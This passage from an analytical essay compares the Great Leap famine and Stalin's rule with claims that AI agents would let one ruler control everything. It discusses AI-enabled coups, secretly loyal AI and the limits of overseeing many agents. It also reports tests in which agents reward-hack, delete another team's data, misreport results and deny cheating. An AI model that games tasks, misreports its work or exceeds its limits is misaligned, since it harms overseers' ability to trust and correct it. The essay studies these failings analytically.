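| Share of estimated harvest taken | 25% | 29% | 40% | 36% |
| Left before any resale to villages | 147 | 141 | 103 | 92 |

The state took a quarter of the harvest in 1957 and 40 per cent in 1959. Because reports exaggerated the 1959 harvest, the state's share still looked like a quarter to anyone in Beijing who believed them, and the burden on the peasants seemed hardly to have changed.

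When collectors couldn't find the grain, many officials concluded that peasants were hiding it. They ransacked homes, detained heads of households and cut off rations. In February 1959 Mao himself circulated a report from Guangdong about uncovering hidden grain, and commented that the problem was common across the country. Some peasants did hide grain, and hungry people ate crops still green in the fields, as James C. Scott recounts in his London Review of Books review of *Tombstone*, Yang Jisheng's history of the famine. This made the false reports very hard to disprove from below, because a collector couldn't tell a village that had no grain from one that had hidden it.

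### Ambition and fear

Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, linked officials' excessive grain procurement to ambition. They compared provinces led by full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces led by alternate members, who had much less power and privilege and so more to gain from promotion. Provinces under alternates had an excess procurement ratio about 3 per cent higher and about 1.11 more excess deaths per thousand people, which would be about 44,000 deaths in a province of 40 million. They wrote that rank alone could explain 16.83 per cent of the excess death rate.

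These numbers are no longer safe to use. A 2023 editors' notice in the American Political Science Review, *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, warned of possible errors in the models and indicators that "make the core findings unreliable", and said the original data were unavailable. It referred readers to a critique by Dali Yang, Huayu Xu and Ran Tao and to a later article by Kung, one of the two economists. That article, *The Emperor Strikes Back* (2014), compared leaders ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership, and found a gap in procurement three times the average one. This fits the career argument, since the people closest to promotion had the most reason to impress. But China had fewer than thirty provinces, so only a few leaders can have been near the line.

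He and Wu emphasise fear and compare far more places. They used county histories to collect the number of people purged as rightists in 1,389 counties, an average of 180 in each. They then tested whether counties with more victims changed more during the Leap, allowing for differences in population, rainfall, farm productivity and party membership. They counted a county as over-taxed if procurement left less than 165 kilograms of grain per person for the year, roughly a subsistence ration.

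A county with 226 victims was 11 percentage points more likely to be over-taxed than a county with 55. Its death rate in a famine year was about 8 per cent higher, at 28 per thousand instead of 26. For two earlier campaigns of repression, which had nothing to do with grain policy, He and Wu found no such effect. This makes it less likely that some counties were simply harsher in every campaign.

Their evidence that fear did harm through false reports is weaker. They matched 1,888 record yields reported in the *People's Daily* to counties. The same difference in purge victims raised a county's chance of announcing a record in a given year by only about two percentage points, and the estimate is barely statistically significant. Frightened officials may have done more harm by taking too much from the villages than by exaggerating harvests in the national newspaper. But most exaggeration never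 reached the newspaper, so the test may miss much of it.

### Fixed quotas or missing information

Ambition and fear can explain why officials lied, but Beijing also kept taking grain after people had begun to starve. Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared, in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (2015), explain this in a way that doesn't depend on false reports. They found that rural death rates during the famine were higher in places that produced more food per person, which was not the case in other years. Average food supplies in the countryside were also large enough to have prevented mass starvation if shared evenly.

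They argue that the state caused this by fixing quotas in advance and taking a larger share from productive regions. Suppose everyone needs 100 units of grain. A rich region expects to produce 200 per person and owes 100, while a poor region expects 100 and owes nothing. If both harvests are a fifth smaller than expected, the rich region produces 160 and keeps 60 after meeting its quota, while the poor region keeps all 80 it produces. People in the richer region are hungrier, although the two regions together produced more than enough for everyone. Meng and her colleagues estimate that this inflexibility accounts for about a third to two-fifths of the deaths.

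Fan and colleagues object that the system had been flexible before. After the Yangtze floods of 1954, the state reduced procurement in Hubei from 1.95 to 1.5 million tons and sent grain to the province. They think quotas stopped following harvests in 1959 and 1960 because the central government no longer knew how large the harvests were.

To test this, Fan and colleagues looked at who controlled which grain. Beijing decided how much each province sent out. From 1958, provincial officials decided how much of the remaining grain to sell back to villages that had run short. How officials at each level used their grain might therefore show what they knew. The table uses provincial records for 1954–1966 to estimate what happened when a province's harvest fell 100 tons below its 1955–1957 average.

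| Year | Change in grain sent out (tons) | Change in grain sold back to villages (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | −28 | +22 |
| 1956 | −29 | +26 |
| 1958 | −3 | +13 |
| 1959 | +4 | +15 |
| 1960 | −4 | +11 |
| 1961 | −12 | +5 |

The transfers for 1958, 1959 and 1960 are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Beijing did not spare the provinces with the worst harvests in those years, although provincial officials were already sending more grain back to the villages. They often took it from state granaries without telling Beijing, so they knew about the shortage while some of them were still reporting record crops.

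This is good evidence of what the provinces knew but weaker evidence of what Beijing knew. The method assumes that the leaders would have sent relief if they had known about the famine. The figures would look the same if the leaders had known and put the cities, industry and exports first. Fan and colleagues also find that in 1959 provinces with more deaths sent out more grain, but removing grain causes deaths, so this pattern too could have arisen whatever Beijing knew.

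The two explanations are compatible, since false reports could set a quota too high and an inflexible system could then keep it there after the harvest failed. But they suggest different remedies. An honest count would have saved most of the victims if Fan and colleagues are right, but many would still have died if Meng and her colleagues are right, because the quotas could not be changed quickly enough once the harvest came in.

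### What Mao knew

Mao probably believed in the great harvest of 1958, at least for a time. The best evidence is that he proposed sowing less grain, which would make no sense if he expected a shortage. The sown area fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959. Grain exports are weaker evidence. They reached 4.16 million tons in 1959, a record for the decade, but China's leaders might have exported grain even in a bad year, since Zhou Enlai had argued that the country should eat less rather than break contracts it had signed abroad.

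But by late 1958, Mao knew that many reports were false. In November he told a meeting in Wuchang about a commune that had borrowed 200 pigs to show visitors and returned them afterwards. He also condemned officials for working peasants to exhaustion without enough food or rest. Bernstein (2006), in *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960*, points out that Mao even recognized that the pressure anti-rightist campaigns had put on officials was a major cause of the abuses.

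On 17 April 1959 Mao told Zhou to prepare a document on the "big problem" of 25.17 million people without food in fifteen provinces, and to send it to the provinces' party secretaries. The grain that China exported that year would have fed about that many people for a year at 165 kilograms each. On 29 April Mao wrote to officials down to the level of village production teams, telling them to promise only the yields they could achieve. He added that many lies came from pressure by superiors.

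Some historians go further, including Dikötter, who writes in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine* that Mao received many reports of the horror and, at a meeting in Shanghai on 25 March 1959, ordered the party to take up to a third of the grain. Dikötter quotes Mao as saying that it was better to let half of the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. Critics, including the historian Anthony Garnaut, reply that Mao was talking about industrial projects and wanted to cancel half of them so that the rest would get enough materials. The remark is therefore poor evidence that he meant to starve anyone. The April document is better evidence of his knowledge, because he ordered it himself and its title gives a number of hungry people.

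### Peng Dehuai at Lushan

In July 1959 the leaders gathered at Lushan, a mountain resort in Jiangxi, for a meeting that Mao had intended to correct the Leap's excesses. On 14 July Peng Dehuai, the defence minister and former commander in Korea, wrote Mao a private letter criticising the false reports and what he called petty-bourgeois fanaticism. He did not mention famine, and much of what he wrote resembled Mao's complaints of the previous months.

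Mao circulated the letter to the meeting and answered it in a speech on 23 July. He admitted that he did not understand industrial planning and had failed to foresee that coal and iron would need wagons to carry them. He also said he had been a little fanatical in treasuring the draft rules of the Chayashan commune in Henan, which had grown out of the cooperative behind the wheat record of June 1958.

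He then turned the meeting against Peng. In August the Central Committee condemned Peng and several others as an anti-party group, and in September Lin Biao replaced Peng as defence minister. At the August session, the committee also cut the official figure for the 1958 harvest from 375 to 250 million tons. The new figure was still too high, but by cutting it the committee conceded much of what Peng had written about exaggeration.

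Mao then launched a new nationwide campaign against "right opportunists" and revived the Leap. On 30 August he sent out a cheerful report from Guizhou about grain, with a comment mocking critics for waving "a few chicken feathers and garlic skins" as their banner. The provincial police counted about 2.5 million deaths from starvation in Guizhou between 1959 and 1961, nearly 15 per cent of its population. Wang considers this count too low.

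### Misled or unwilling to listen

Fan and colleagues think the central leaders were largely unaware of the famine until the end of 1960. They argue that Mao's party depended on the peasants, that he knew famines had brought down dynasties, and that he reversed most of the Leap's policies once he understood. Bernstein thinks Mao "wilfully ignored" what he had learned in the Leap's first winter. Zhou also concludes from Chinese archives, in *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence* (2016), that the Leap's failure was quickly evident and that the authorities purposefully ignored it.

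The disagreement is smaller if we separate what Mao knew about the size of the harvest from what he knew about hunger. In late 1958 he and most of his colleagues badly overestimated the harvest. By April 1959 he knew that millions were short of food and that pressure from above made officials lie. He may not have known how many were dying in 1960, but after Lushan he had good reason to distrust any official who reported that all was well. He therefore bears more blame for 1960, when about ten million people died by Fan and colleagues' estimate, than for the mistakes of 1958.

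A leader who lacks information can send inspectors, compare reports and ask statisticians for the figures they have kept back. These steps work much less well once honest answers have become dangerous, because inspectors and statisticians also have careers to protect. Stalin received plain warnings in 1941 that he could reject, but by 1960 many of the warnings Mao needed never left the provinces.

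Peng's punishment was especially damaging because he had told Mao little that was new. A party secretary with thousands of deaths to report could see that a famous marshal had been punished merely for complaining about exaggeration. Even the officials who did report shortages in 1959 soon stopped. Beijing told them to solve the problem themselves, and some months later they reported that they had, although the famine had grown worse. They could not end the hunger without extra grain, and reporting it again would have meant admitting that they had failed.

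The worst known case was in Xinyang, the prefecture in Henan that included the Chayashan commune. At least a million people died there between October 1959 and April 1960, while local leaders stopped refugees from leaving and hid the deaths. Mao learned of the deaths on 24 October 1960, according to Fan and colleagues. He blamed landlords and counter-revolutionaries, who he said had seized power there, and still described the situation in two-thirds of the prefecture as excellent.

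But Mao also sent colleagues to investigate other regions, and asked his bodyguards, who had no grain quotas to meet, to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. In the spring of 1961 Liu Shaoqi went back to his home district in Hunan and found out how false the harvest figures had been. China imported 5.8 million tons of grain that year, up from 66,000 tons in 1960.

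## The argument that AI would let one ruler decide everything

Mao could rely on his bodyguards for reports about their home villages because they had no grain quotas to meet, but he could not send one to every village in China. A ruler who commanded AI systems instead of officials could have as many observers as his computers could run. Some writers conclude that AI would remove the limits Stalin and Mao faced.

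The boldest version of the argument is about companies. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made it in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay he developed with the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He imagines a Google in which AI does all the work. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, can't directly oversee 200,000 employees, but an AI chief executive could, because Google could run as many copies of it as its chips allowed. The copies would replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every change to the company's software and answer every customer. Patel sees no principal-agent problem in such a firm, because everyone in it would work only for the company's profits and have the judgement to see what mattered. He is 25 per cent sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work.

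Dean Ball, who later became the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, applied the same idea to government. In March 2025 he wrote that a chief executive's orders lose fidelity at each level of management, while AI agents would carry them out in unison. He thought this might let a president control the executive branch absolutely. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi quote him in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute and argue that AI can't replace bureaucracy in this way.

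*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is about seizing and keeping power more than about efficiency. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to help. AI that surpassed the best human experts could replace these people with systems loyal to one person. If such AI needed no more computation than a human brain, a leading company could run between a million and ten billion copies by 2030. A ruler doesn't need to make good decisions to seize or keep power, and Mao stayed in power through the famine.

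AI would let a ruler decide everything, and decide it well, only if five premises hold. The first is that lack of time was the main limit on rulers like Stalin and Mao, and the second is that copies of an AI would remove that limit. The other three are that the copies would want what the ruler wants, that he could tell them what that is, and that he could check what they had done.

### More capacity at the centre

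Some Soviet failures do seem to have come from a shortage of time and staff. In 1933, applicants for trucks sent detailed calculations that never reached Molotov's commission because only three people were sorting the requests. An AI system could have read every page. Gosplan could set targets for only a small part of what the economy produced, and with more capacity it could have covered much more.

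*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) turns this argument into an economic model. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could gather the knowledge needed to run an economy, because it is scattered among people on the spot and much of it is hard to put into words. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI makes this knowledge easier to gather and lets headquarters process more of it. Walmart's head office, for example, can now learn from sales data what only a local shopkeeper used to know about customers.

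In their model, headquarters has $N$ local units but can process information about only $\bar{K}$ of them. Joint direction multiplies the return on a manager's extra effort by $\lambda$. Without headquarters, the manager could still get a share $\alpha$ of the uncoordinated return. Central ownership is sure to produce more than local ownership if

$$\lambda > \frac{N}{\bar{K}}\left(1+\frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right)$$

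With 100 factories and an $\alpha$ of one half, a headquarters that can follow only 20 factories needs coordination to multiply returns by about 7.6 before central ownership is sure to win. If it can follow all 100, a factor of about 1.5 is enough.

The model supports the claim that more capacity favours the centre. But in the model, headquarters either has a piece of local knowledge or lacks it, and nobody sends in a false report. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list cases that would still favour local decisions, such as rare situations with little data and events that nobody foresaw when writing a contract. They expect fewer such cases as AI improves, which seems reasonable.

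Lack of time explains much less about other failures. Malenkov and Beria could have explained their ideas for reforming the Gulag to Stalin in an evening, but they thought it too dangerous. A defender of AI rule can reply that an AI adviser could raise the subject because it would have no career or life to lose. That is a good answer about the Gulag, but it doesn't apply to June 1941, when Stalin read the accurate warning of 17 June and rejected it.

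### A million decisions a day

A ruler can add more AI agents, but he still has only his own time to supervise them. Suppose the agents handle a million decisions a day and refer 0.1 per cent of them to him. If he spent three minutes on each, a day's thousand referrals would take him 50 hours. In a ten-hour day he could deal with only 200, or 0.02 per cent of the total, and the agents would make the other 999,800 decisions without him.

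Even 200 decisions a day, at three minutes each, is about twenty times what the Politburo settled in the 1930s. The ruler could get through all thousand referrals in ten hours by giving each one 36 seconds, but at that speed he would be doing little more than signing them. The three-minute figure is a guess. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats it as a crucial open question how many AI agents one expert can oversee without tiring or making too many mistakes.

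The ruler therefore delegates his power mainly through the rule for choosing the 200 cases. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, draws on the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority. A superior can keep the formal right to decide while real authority passes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. Here the ruler has the formal right to settle all million questions, but the agents, or whoever wrote their referral rule, decide which ones he hears about.

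A rule for which cases the agents should refer to the ruler is hard to write. If they refer whatever they are unsure about, he will never see the mistakes they make confidently. To refer whatever is important, they would have to know in advance what he will consider important. In August 1934 Kaganovich played down the case of Nakhaev, an officer who had told some unarmed trainees to seize a guardhouse, but Stalin turned it into a spy case. A year later a miner's record shift became a national campaign, although the letters to Stalin hardly mentioned it. No obvious rule would have sent Stalin both cases at the start.

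The best reply is that the ruler should set general rules and let the agents apply them, without looking at single cases at all. Mao set such a rule when he told his commanders to attack only with at least three times the enemy's numbers. One rule like this could cover thousands of decisions, and a sensible ruler would probably use AI this way. If the agents applied his rules as he meant them, he would have far more control than Stalin had. But he would be making policy and delegating the decisions, so this reply supports a much more modest claim than the one in Patel's essay.

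Referring decisions to the ruler also takes time. On 3 October 1948 Mao was still arguing against a proposal that Lin Biao had dropped ten hours earlier. AI agents could exchange messages almost instantly, but a question reserved for the ruler would still have to wait if he was asleep.

### Agents that share the ruler's aims

Soviet ministries hid part of what they could produce so that Moscow would not raise their targets. In 1937 regional police chiefs asked for higher execution limits, partly to protect themselves. An AI agent might do neither. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that such an agent has no interests of its own, so it does not put leisure, perks or a bigger department ahead of its superior's goals. It would also have no fear of blame, which drives the dictator's curse. If this holds, it is the largest advantage AI agents would have over officials.

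Davidson and colleagues don't expect this loyalty by default. They think there will be pressure to make government AI follow the law as well as the leader, and that a leader might overcome it, especially in a crisis. They also warn that someone at the company that builds a system, or a foreign government, could train it to be secretly loyal to them while it appears to serve the ruler. Stalin's officials were disloyal one at a time, in different ways and for different reasons, but one compromised AI could be copied into a whole workforce with the same hidden aim.

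Even complete loyalty isn't enough for a ruler to hand over every decision, because an agent that wants what he wants may still hold different beliefs. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) works out what he would need. A principal faces a set of options and can either choose one herself or let an agent choose. The agent shares her payoffs but acts on its own beliefs. If $S$ is the payoff from the agent's choice and $O$ the payoff from any single option, she should delegate whatever the decision only if

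$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[S] \ge \mathbb{E}_\pi[O]$$

for every option in every possible set, where $\pi$ stands for her own beliefs. The paper gives a theorem that this holds exactly when she *totally trusts* the agent. This means that whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, she comes to expect at least that amount too. If the agent expects a harvest of 200 million tons or more, for example, so must she. For particular kinds of decision, weaker trust can be enough.

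Su Yu's objection of 1948 shows why this condition is so demanding. Su and Mao both wanted to defeat the Nationalists, but they disagreed about whether sending three columns across the Yangtze would draw the best Nationalist troops south. An agent with Mao's aims and beliefs would have crossed the river, and nobody would have told Mao that the plan was bad. If the agent had held Su's beliefs instead, it would have objected, but Mao would then have had to decide whether to believe it, as he did with Su over three months and a meeting. He could have skipped that step only by agreeing beforehand that the agent's judgement was always better than his own, and then he would hardly have been deciding anything.

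The same problem applies to the warnings of 1941. Assistants that shared Stalin's opinion of the source in the German air force would also have rejected the report, no matter how many of them he had.

### Telling the agents what he wants

An AI agent pursues the goal someone has written down for it, which may differ from the goal that person had in mind. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an agent that is told to resolve customers' complaints quickly and closes them without resolving them. Davidson and colleagues concede that correct behaviour may be very difficult to specify, because laws, instructions and moral standards often conflict.

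Stalin sometimes settled on what he wanted only after hearing the arguments. In December 1947 he demanded a deep cut in the investment plan, but gave up most of the cut after Voznesensky objected. An agent that carried out his first instruction would have imposed all of it. A defender of the argument could reply that a good AI would have objected as Voznesensky did, and with less to fear. It might have, if its makers had trained it to disagree when it should and not just to please.

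Farrell and Shalizi's more basic objection is that government agencies constantly choose between aims that have no common measure. In the 1930s the American Work Projects Administration had to weigh stimulating the economy against giving immediate help to the unemployed. An optimiser can't make that choice until somebody specifies how much of one aim is worth giving up for the other. Farrell and Shalizi quote the computer scientist Benjamin Recht: "you can't optimize a trade-off". Officials at every level make such choices as they adjust to one another, so a large part of government's work is not a matter of passing orders down accurately.

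They also argue that any statistical model, including kinds of AI not yet invented, handles unusual cases worse because its makers train it to do well on average. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect that weakness to shrink. Whoever is right, the point about trade-offs would apply to a machine of any ability. AI government would still be possible, since someone could choose the weights in those trade-offs or let the AI choose them, but the ruler can't personally choose them for every case.

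One possible answer is for the AI to work out the ruler's preferences from what he has said and done. Farrell and Shalizi accept that language models are well suited to this. For instance, a model could explain how a general slogan applies to the ball-bearing industry, even if no leader had ever written about that industry.

The summer of 1966 is a hard case for the argument that AI would let one ruler decide everything. Liu Shaoqi and Deng Xiaoping guessed from earlier campaigns that Mao would accept work teams in the universities, and a model trained on everything he had written would probably have predicted the same. In July he condemned the teams before he had decided what to do with them. He probably didn't yet know in June what he wanted, so nobody could have specified it.

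### Checking the results

Some provincial statisticians probably had the true harvest figures for 1958 and kept them back. Contrary to what Hayek's argument would suggest, the figures were not too scattered or too hard to put into words for the centre to use. Making local knowledge easier to transfer does little if the people who hold it are afraid to share it.

AI could still have helped. In 1959 provincial officials were selling more grain back to hungry villages while some of them reported record crops. A system with access to both the granaries' books and the harvest reports could have detected the contradiction quickly. This is the defenders' strongest reply, and it would be stronger if sensors measured crops without relying on officials.

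Farrell and Shalizi, who cite the false harvest figures under Mao, expect officials to adapt. If leaders judge local officials by AI-written reports, the officials can have their staff write documents that lead the AI to report success. Davidson and colleagues add that AI systems will by default have less context than people and be easier to fool. A granary clerk who knows that an AI compares his books with the harvest report has a reason to falsify both. Farrell and Shalizi don't claim to know whether leaders or officials would win, but their "hesitant bet" is that a bureaucracy using AI will be harder to control than its supporters hope or its critics fear.

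Replacing the officials with AI agents would remove the motive to lie, but the ruler would still have to find the agents' mistakes. Suppose the agents make a million decisions a day and one in every 10,000 is badly wrong. That is 36,500 bad decisions a year. If the ruler spends an hour a day checking decisions at random, at three minutes each, he checks 7,300 a year and on average finds fewer than one bad one. He can have other AI systems check for him, but then he has to trust those systems, as Stalin had to trust Gosplan.

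The ruler could judge the agents by overall results instead of single decisions, provided he had a measure of success that they didn't produce themselves. Patel accepts that even an automated firm needs such a measure, and expects profits and losses to provide it. A ruler who controls the whole economy may have nothing comparable, just as Mao had no market price of grain from which he could see the famine coming. A ruler has a better measure in wartime, because combat tests his weapons.

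Better checking also would not have been enough after April 1959. Mao knew by then that millions of people were short of food, but he still revived the Leap that autumn.

### Depending on a system he can't judge

In a June 2020 conversation with Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, the historian Yuval Noah Harari described how a leader might lose control without any rebellion by machines (Barmé 2020, *Viral Alarm*). In his example, a prime minister receives a warning from an algorithm that a financial crisis is coming and that she must act. The reasons can't be explained to her, because no human brain could analyse the data. She remains in office, but a system she "cannot even understand" makes the important decisions.

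Harari's favourite setting for such a story was the Chinese Communist Party. Its leaders let an algorithm appoint local officials and come to trust its choices without understanding them. By the time the Politburo decides this has gone too far, the algorithm has appointed everyone below the Politburo. He thinks dictatorships are more vulnerable to this than democracies, because only a handful of people have to trust the algorithm. The scenario has a precedent in Stalin, who drew much of his power from the party bodies that controlled appointments.

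In a later interview, *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, Harari and Gardels discussed whether AI would succeed where the overloaded Soviet centre had failed. Harari answered that AI also makes mistakes, and that a dictatorship would have no mechanism to correct them. He added that autocrats have always feared powerful subordinates, and that for an AI, manipulating a paranoid ruler would be "like stealing candy from a baby". He cited the concubines, eunuchs and counsellors who had always known how to manipulate such rulers. But those courtiers had aims of their own, and a system without any would have no reason to manipulate anyone.

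But a ruler can become dependent without anyone plotting against him. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026), a paper on AI in government, gives an example from imperial China. In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of prime minister to hold all executive power himself. The throne then received more documents than one man could handle, so secretaries began attaching a slip with a proposed reply to each. The emperor could approve the draft in red ink or write his own. Approving took a moment, while rejecting a draft meant working through the whole question again, so in practice the secretaries' drafts became the decisions.

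When Stalin was on holiday, he too usually confirmed what his deputies proposed. But he knew a lot about grain and about Kaganovich, and an angry minister could write to him with a different account. A ruler whose AI understood every subject far better than he did would have more trouble telling a good draft from a bad one.

In the automated Google that Patel's essay describes, the executive who sees everything is an AI, and the humans Patel mentions are outside shareholders. He expects the principal-agent problem between shareholders and managers to get worse, because the managers would know everything and the shareholders roughly nothing. A human ruler would be in the same position as the shareholders.

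Tang's answer to Harari was to use several AI assistants that compare notes, so that the others could warn the user if one kept working against his interests. *Behavioural feasible set* cites economic research that supports this idea. In that research, competition between rival advocates limits how much they slant their cases, as long as the losing side can appeal. Stalin had something similar in Gosplan and the ministries, until his colleagues learned to settle their disagreements before they came to him. AI systems from competing suppliers might be less likely than frightened ministers to reach such agreements, but copies of a single system would tend to make the same mistakes.

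## What tests show about AI agents as subordinates

In 2026 several organisations tested AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, on the kind of work a company might give its staff. They measured several failings also seen among Stalin's and Mao's officials, such as false reporting and poor judgement.

### Length of tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures a model's capacity by its *time horizon*. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert and then fit a logistic curve to each model's results. If $h$ is the horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, a model completes a task of $t$ hours with probability

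$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had reached as much as 27 hours by November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. For comparison, Hu Yaobang's team spent twenty days in 1975 on a draft programme for the Academy of Sciences, or about 160 hours per person at eight hours a day. If horizons kept doubling at the reported rate, the longest would grow from 27 to 160 hours in about nine months.

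But a ruler would want officials who succeed more than half the time. If $\beta$ were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of just under seven hours, and 99 per cent only on tasks of about 16 minutes.

The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for errors in the estimates of human time changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. But a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a measured 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than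 going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

Agents also seem to do much worse on everyday requests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do at work. His figures imply that agents complete 80 per cent of tasks that are about 12 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes long at Google. Estimates for the same models based on benchmark scores were 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google.

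Critics told Naam that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. This could explain much of the gap, because if a quarter of the requests were impossible, no agent could reach an 80 per cent success rate at any task length. But rulers also give impossible orders, and the Soviet control commission spent much of its time trying to find out whether failed orders had been feasible. The companies' messy data may therefore be a better guide to government than a benchmark from which testers have removed the impossible tasks.

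### Judgement

METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgement. Its staff asked models to design new tests for AI and found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on its own work, from graphic design to planning research, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. In October 2026 the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) wrote in *We tried to automate Epoch* that they would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of these tasks if a person had submitted it. They had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable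 chart on the first attempt.

A busy reader could easily have missed one of the failures in October. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own mistake had caused them.

A month later, none of six models met Epoch's standard on any task (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Fable 5.2 scored 82 per cent on average and GPT-6.2 Astra 65, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and had trouble picking out the key findings.

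Filipp Golikov made a similar mistake in his report of March 1941, which listed the signs of a German attack and then dismissed them. Golikov knew what Stalin believed and had reason to agree with him, whereas GPT-6 Astra misread its own experiment with no angry superior to satisfy. An agent can therefore send a ruler the right evidence and the wrong conclusion even without fear.

Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in an adviser that has to judge objections. If an AI system had drafted Mao's plan to send Su Yu across the Yangtze and then compared it with Su's alternative, this bias would have favoured the original. Mao was also attached to his plan, but Su could argue with him in person.

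### Cheating

In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security company, began publishing its own safety tests of models from many developers. One test measures *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a good score without properly doing the task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect.

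The table gives the share of runs in which each model cheated, for eight of the twenty models. The figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
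| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

At these rates, an agent given a million tasks would cheat on 8,000 of them with the best model and 628,000 with the worst. The real numbers might be lower, because the scenarios probably offer more chances to cheat than ordinary work does. But 8,000 cases are far more than a ruler could look into.

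Some of this cheating involves no false report. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without filing a report. A Soviet factory director who met his target with metal meant for another factory was doing much the same thing. Like the agent, he answered for one result and achieved it by harming someone else's work.

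The British government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. That was in July, before the newest models in the table appeared. The two sets of results can both be right, since a model counts as having cheated even if it did so in only one run out of a hundred.

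Rates also differ widely between models from the same developer. Google's three models in the table range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent, so a ruler who had tested one model could badly overestimate or underestimate the rate for its successor.

### Why training can reward a false report

An official in 1958 exaggerated his county's harvest because an honest figure could end his career. Developers train AI agents by rewarding some outputs and penalising others, which can lead the agents to exaggerate their results too.

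Suppose an agent has failed at a task and can either admit it or claim success. A false claim earns one point if the grader believes it and loses $c$ points if the grader catches it. Admitting failure loses $a$ points. If the grader believes false claims with probability $p$, the false claim scores better on average when

$$p > \frac{c-a}{1+c}$$

If there is no penalty for admitting failure or for getting caught lying, lying is the better choice whenever it has any chance of success. If getting caught loses nine points and admitting failure loses none, lying is better only when the grader would believe it more than 90 per cent of the time. After the Lushan meeting of 1959, a Chinese official who admitted a shortage could suffer as much as one whose lie was discovered. The penalty for admitting failure, $a$, was therefore about equal to the penalty for getting caught, $c$, and lying was again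 the better choice at almost any odds.

Developers can choose $a$ and $c$ directly, which is an advantage over a frightened bureaucracy. They can remove the penalty for admitting failure and set a high one for deception. But they can penalise only the deception their graders notice, so an agent that has learned to deceive in ways the graders miss will look honest. The harm may also spread to other behaviour. InternetUA cites an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously.

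If a model loses no more points for a wrong answer than for admitting ignorance, it scores better on average by guessing. In one way this is worse than the false reporting by provincial statisticians during the Great Leap Forward. Some of them probably kept the real figures, but when a model guesses, there may be no true figure to recover later.

### Telling the ruler what he wants to hear

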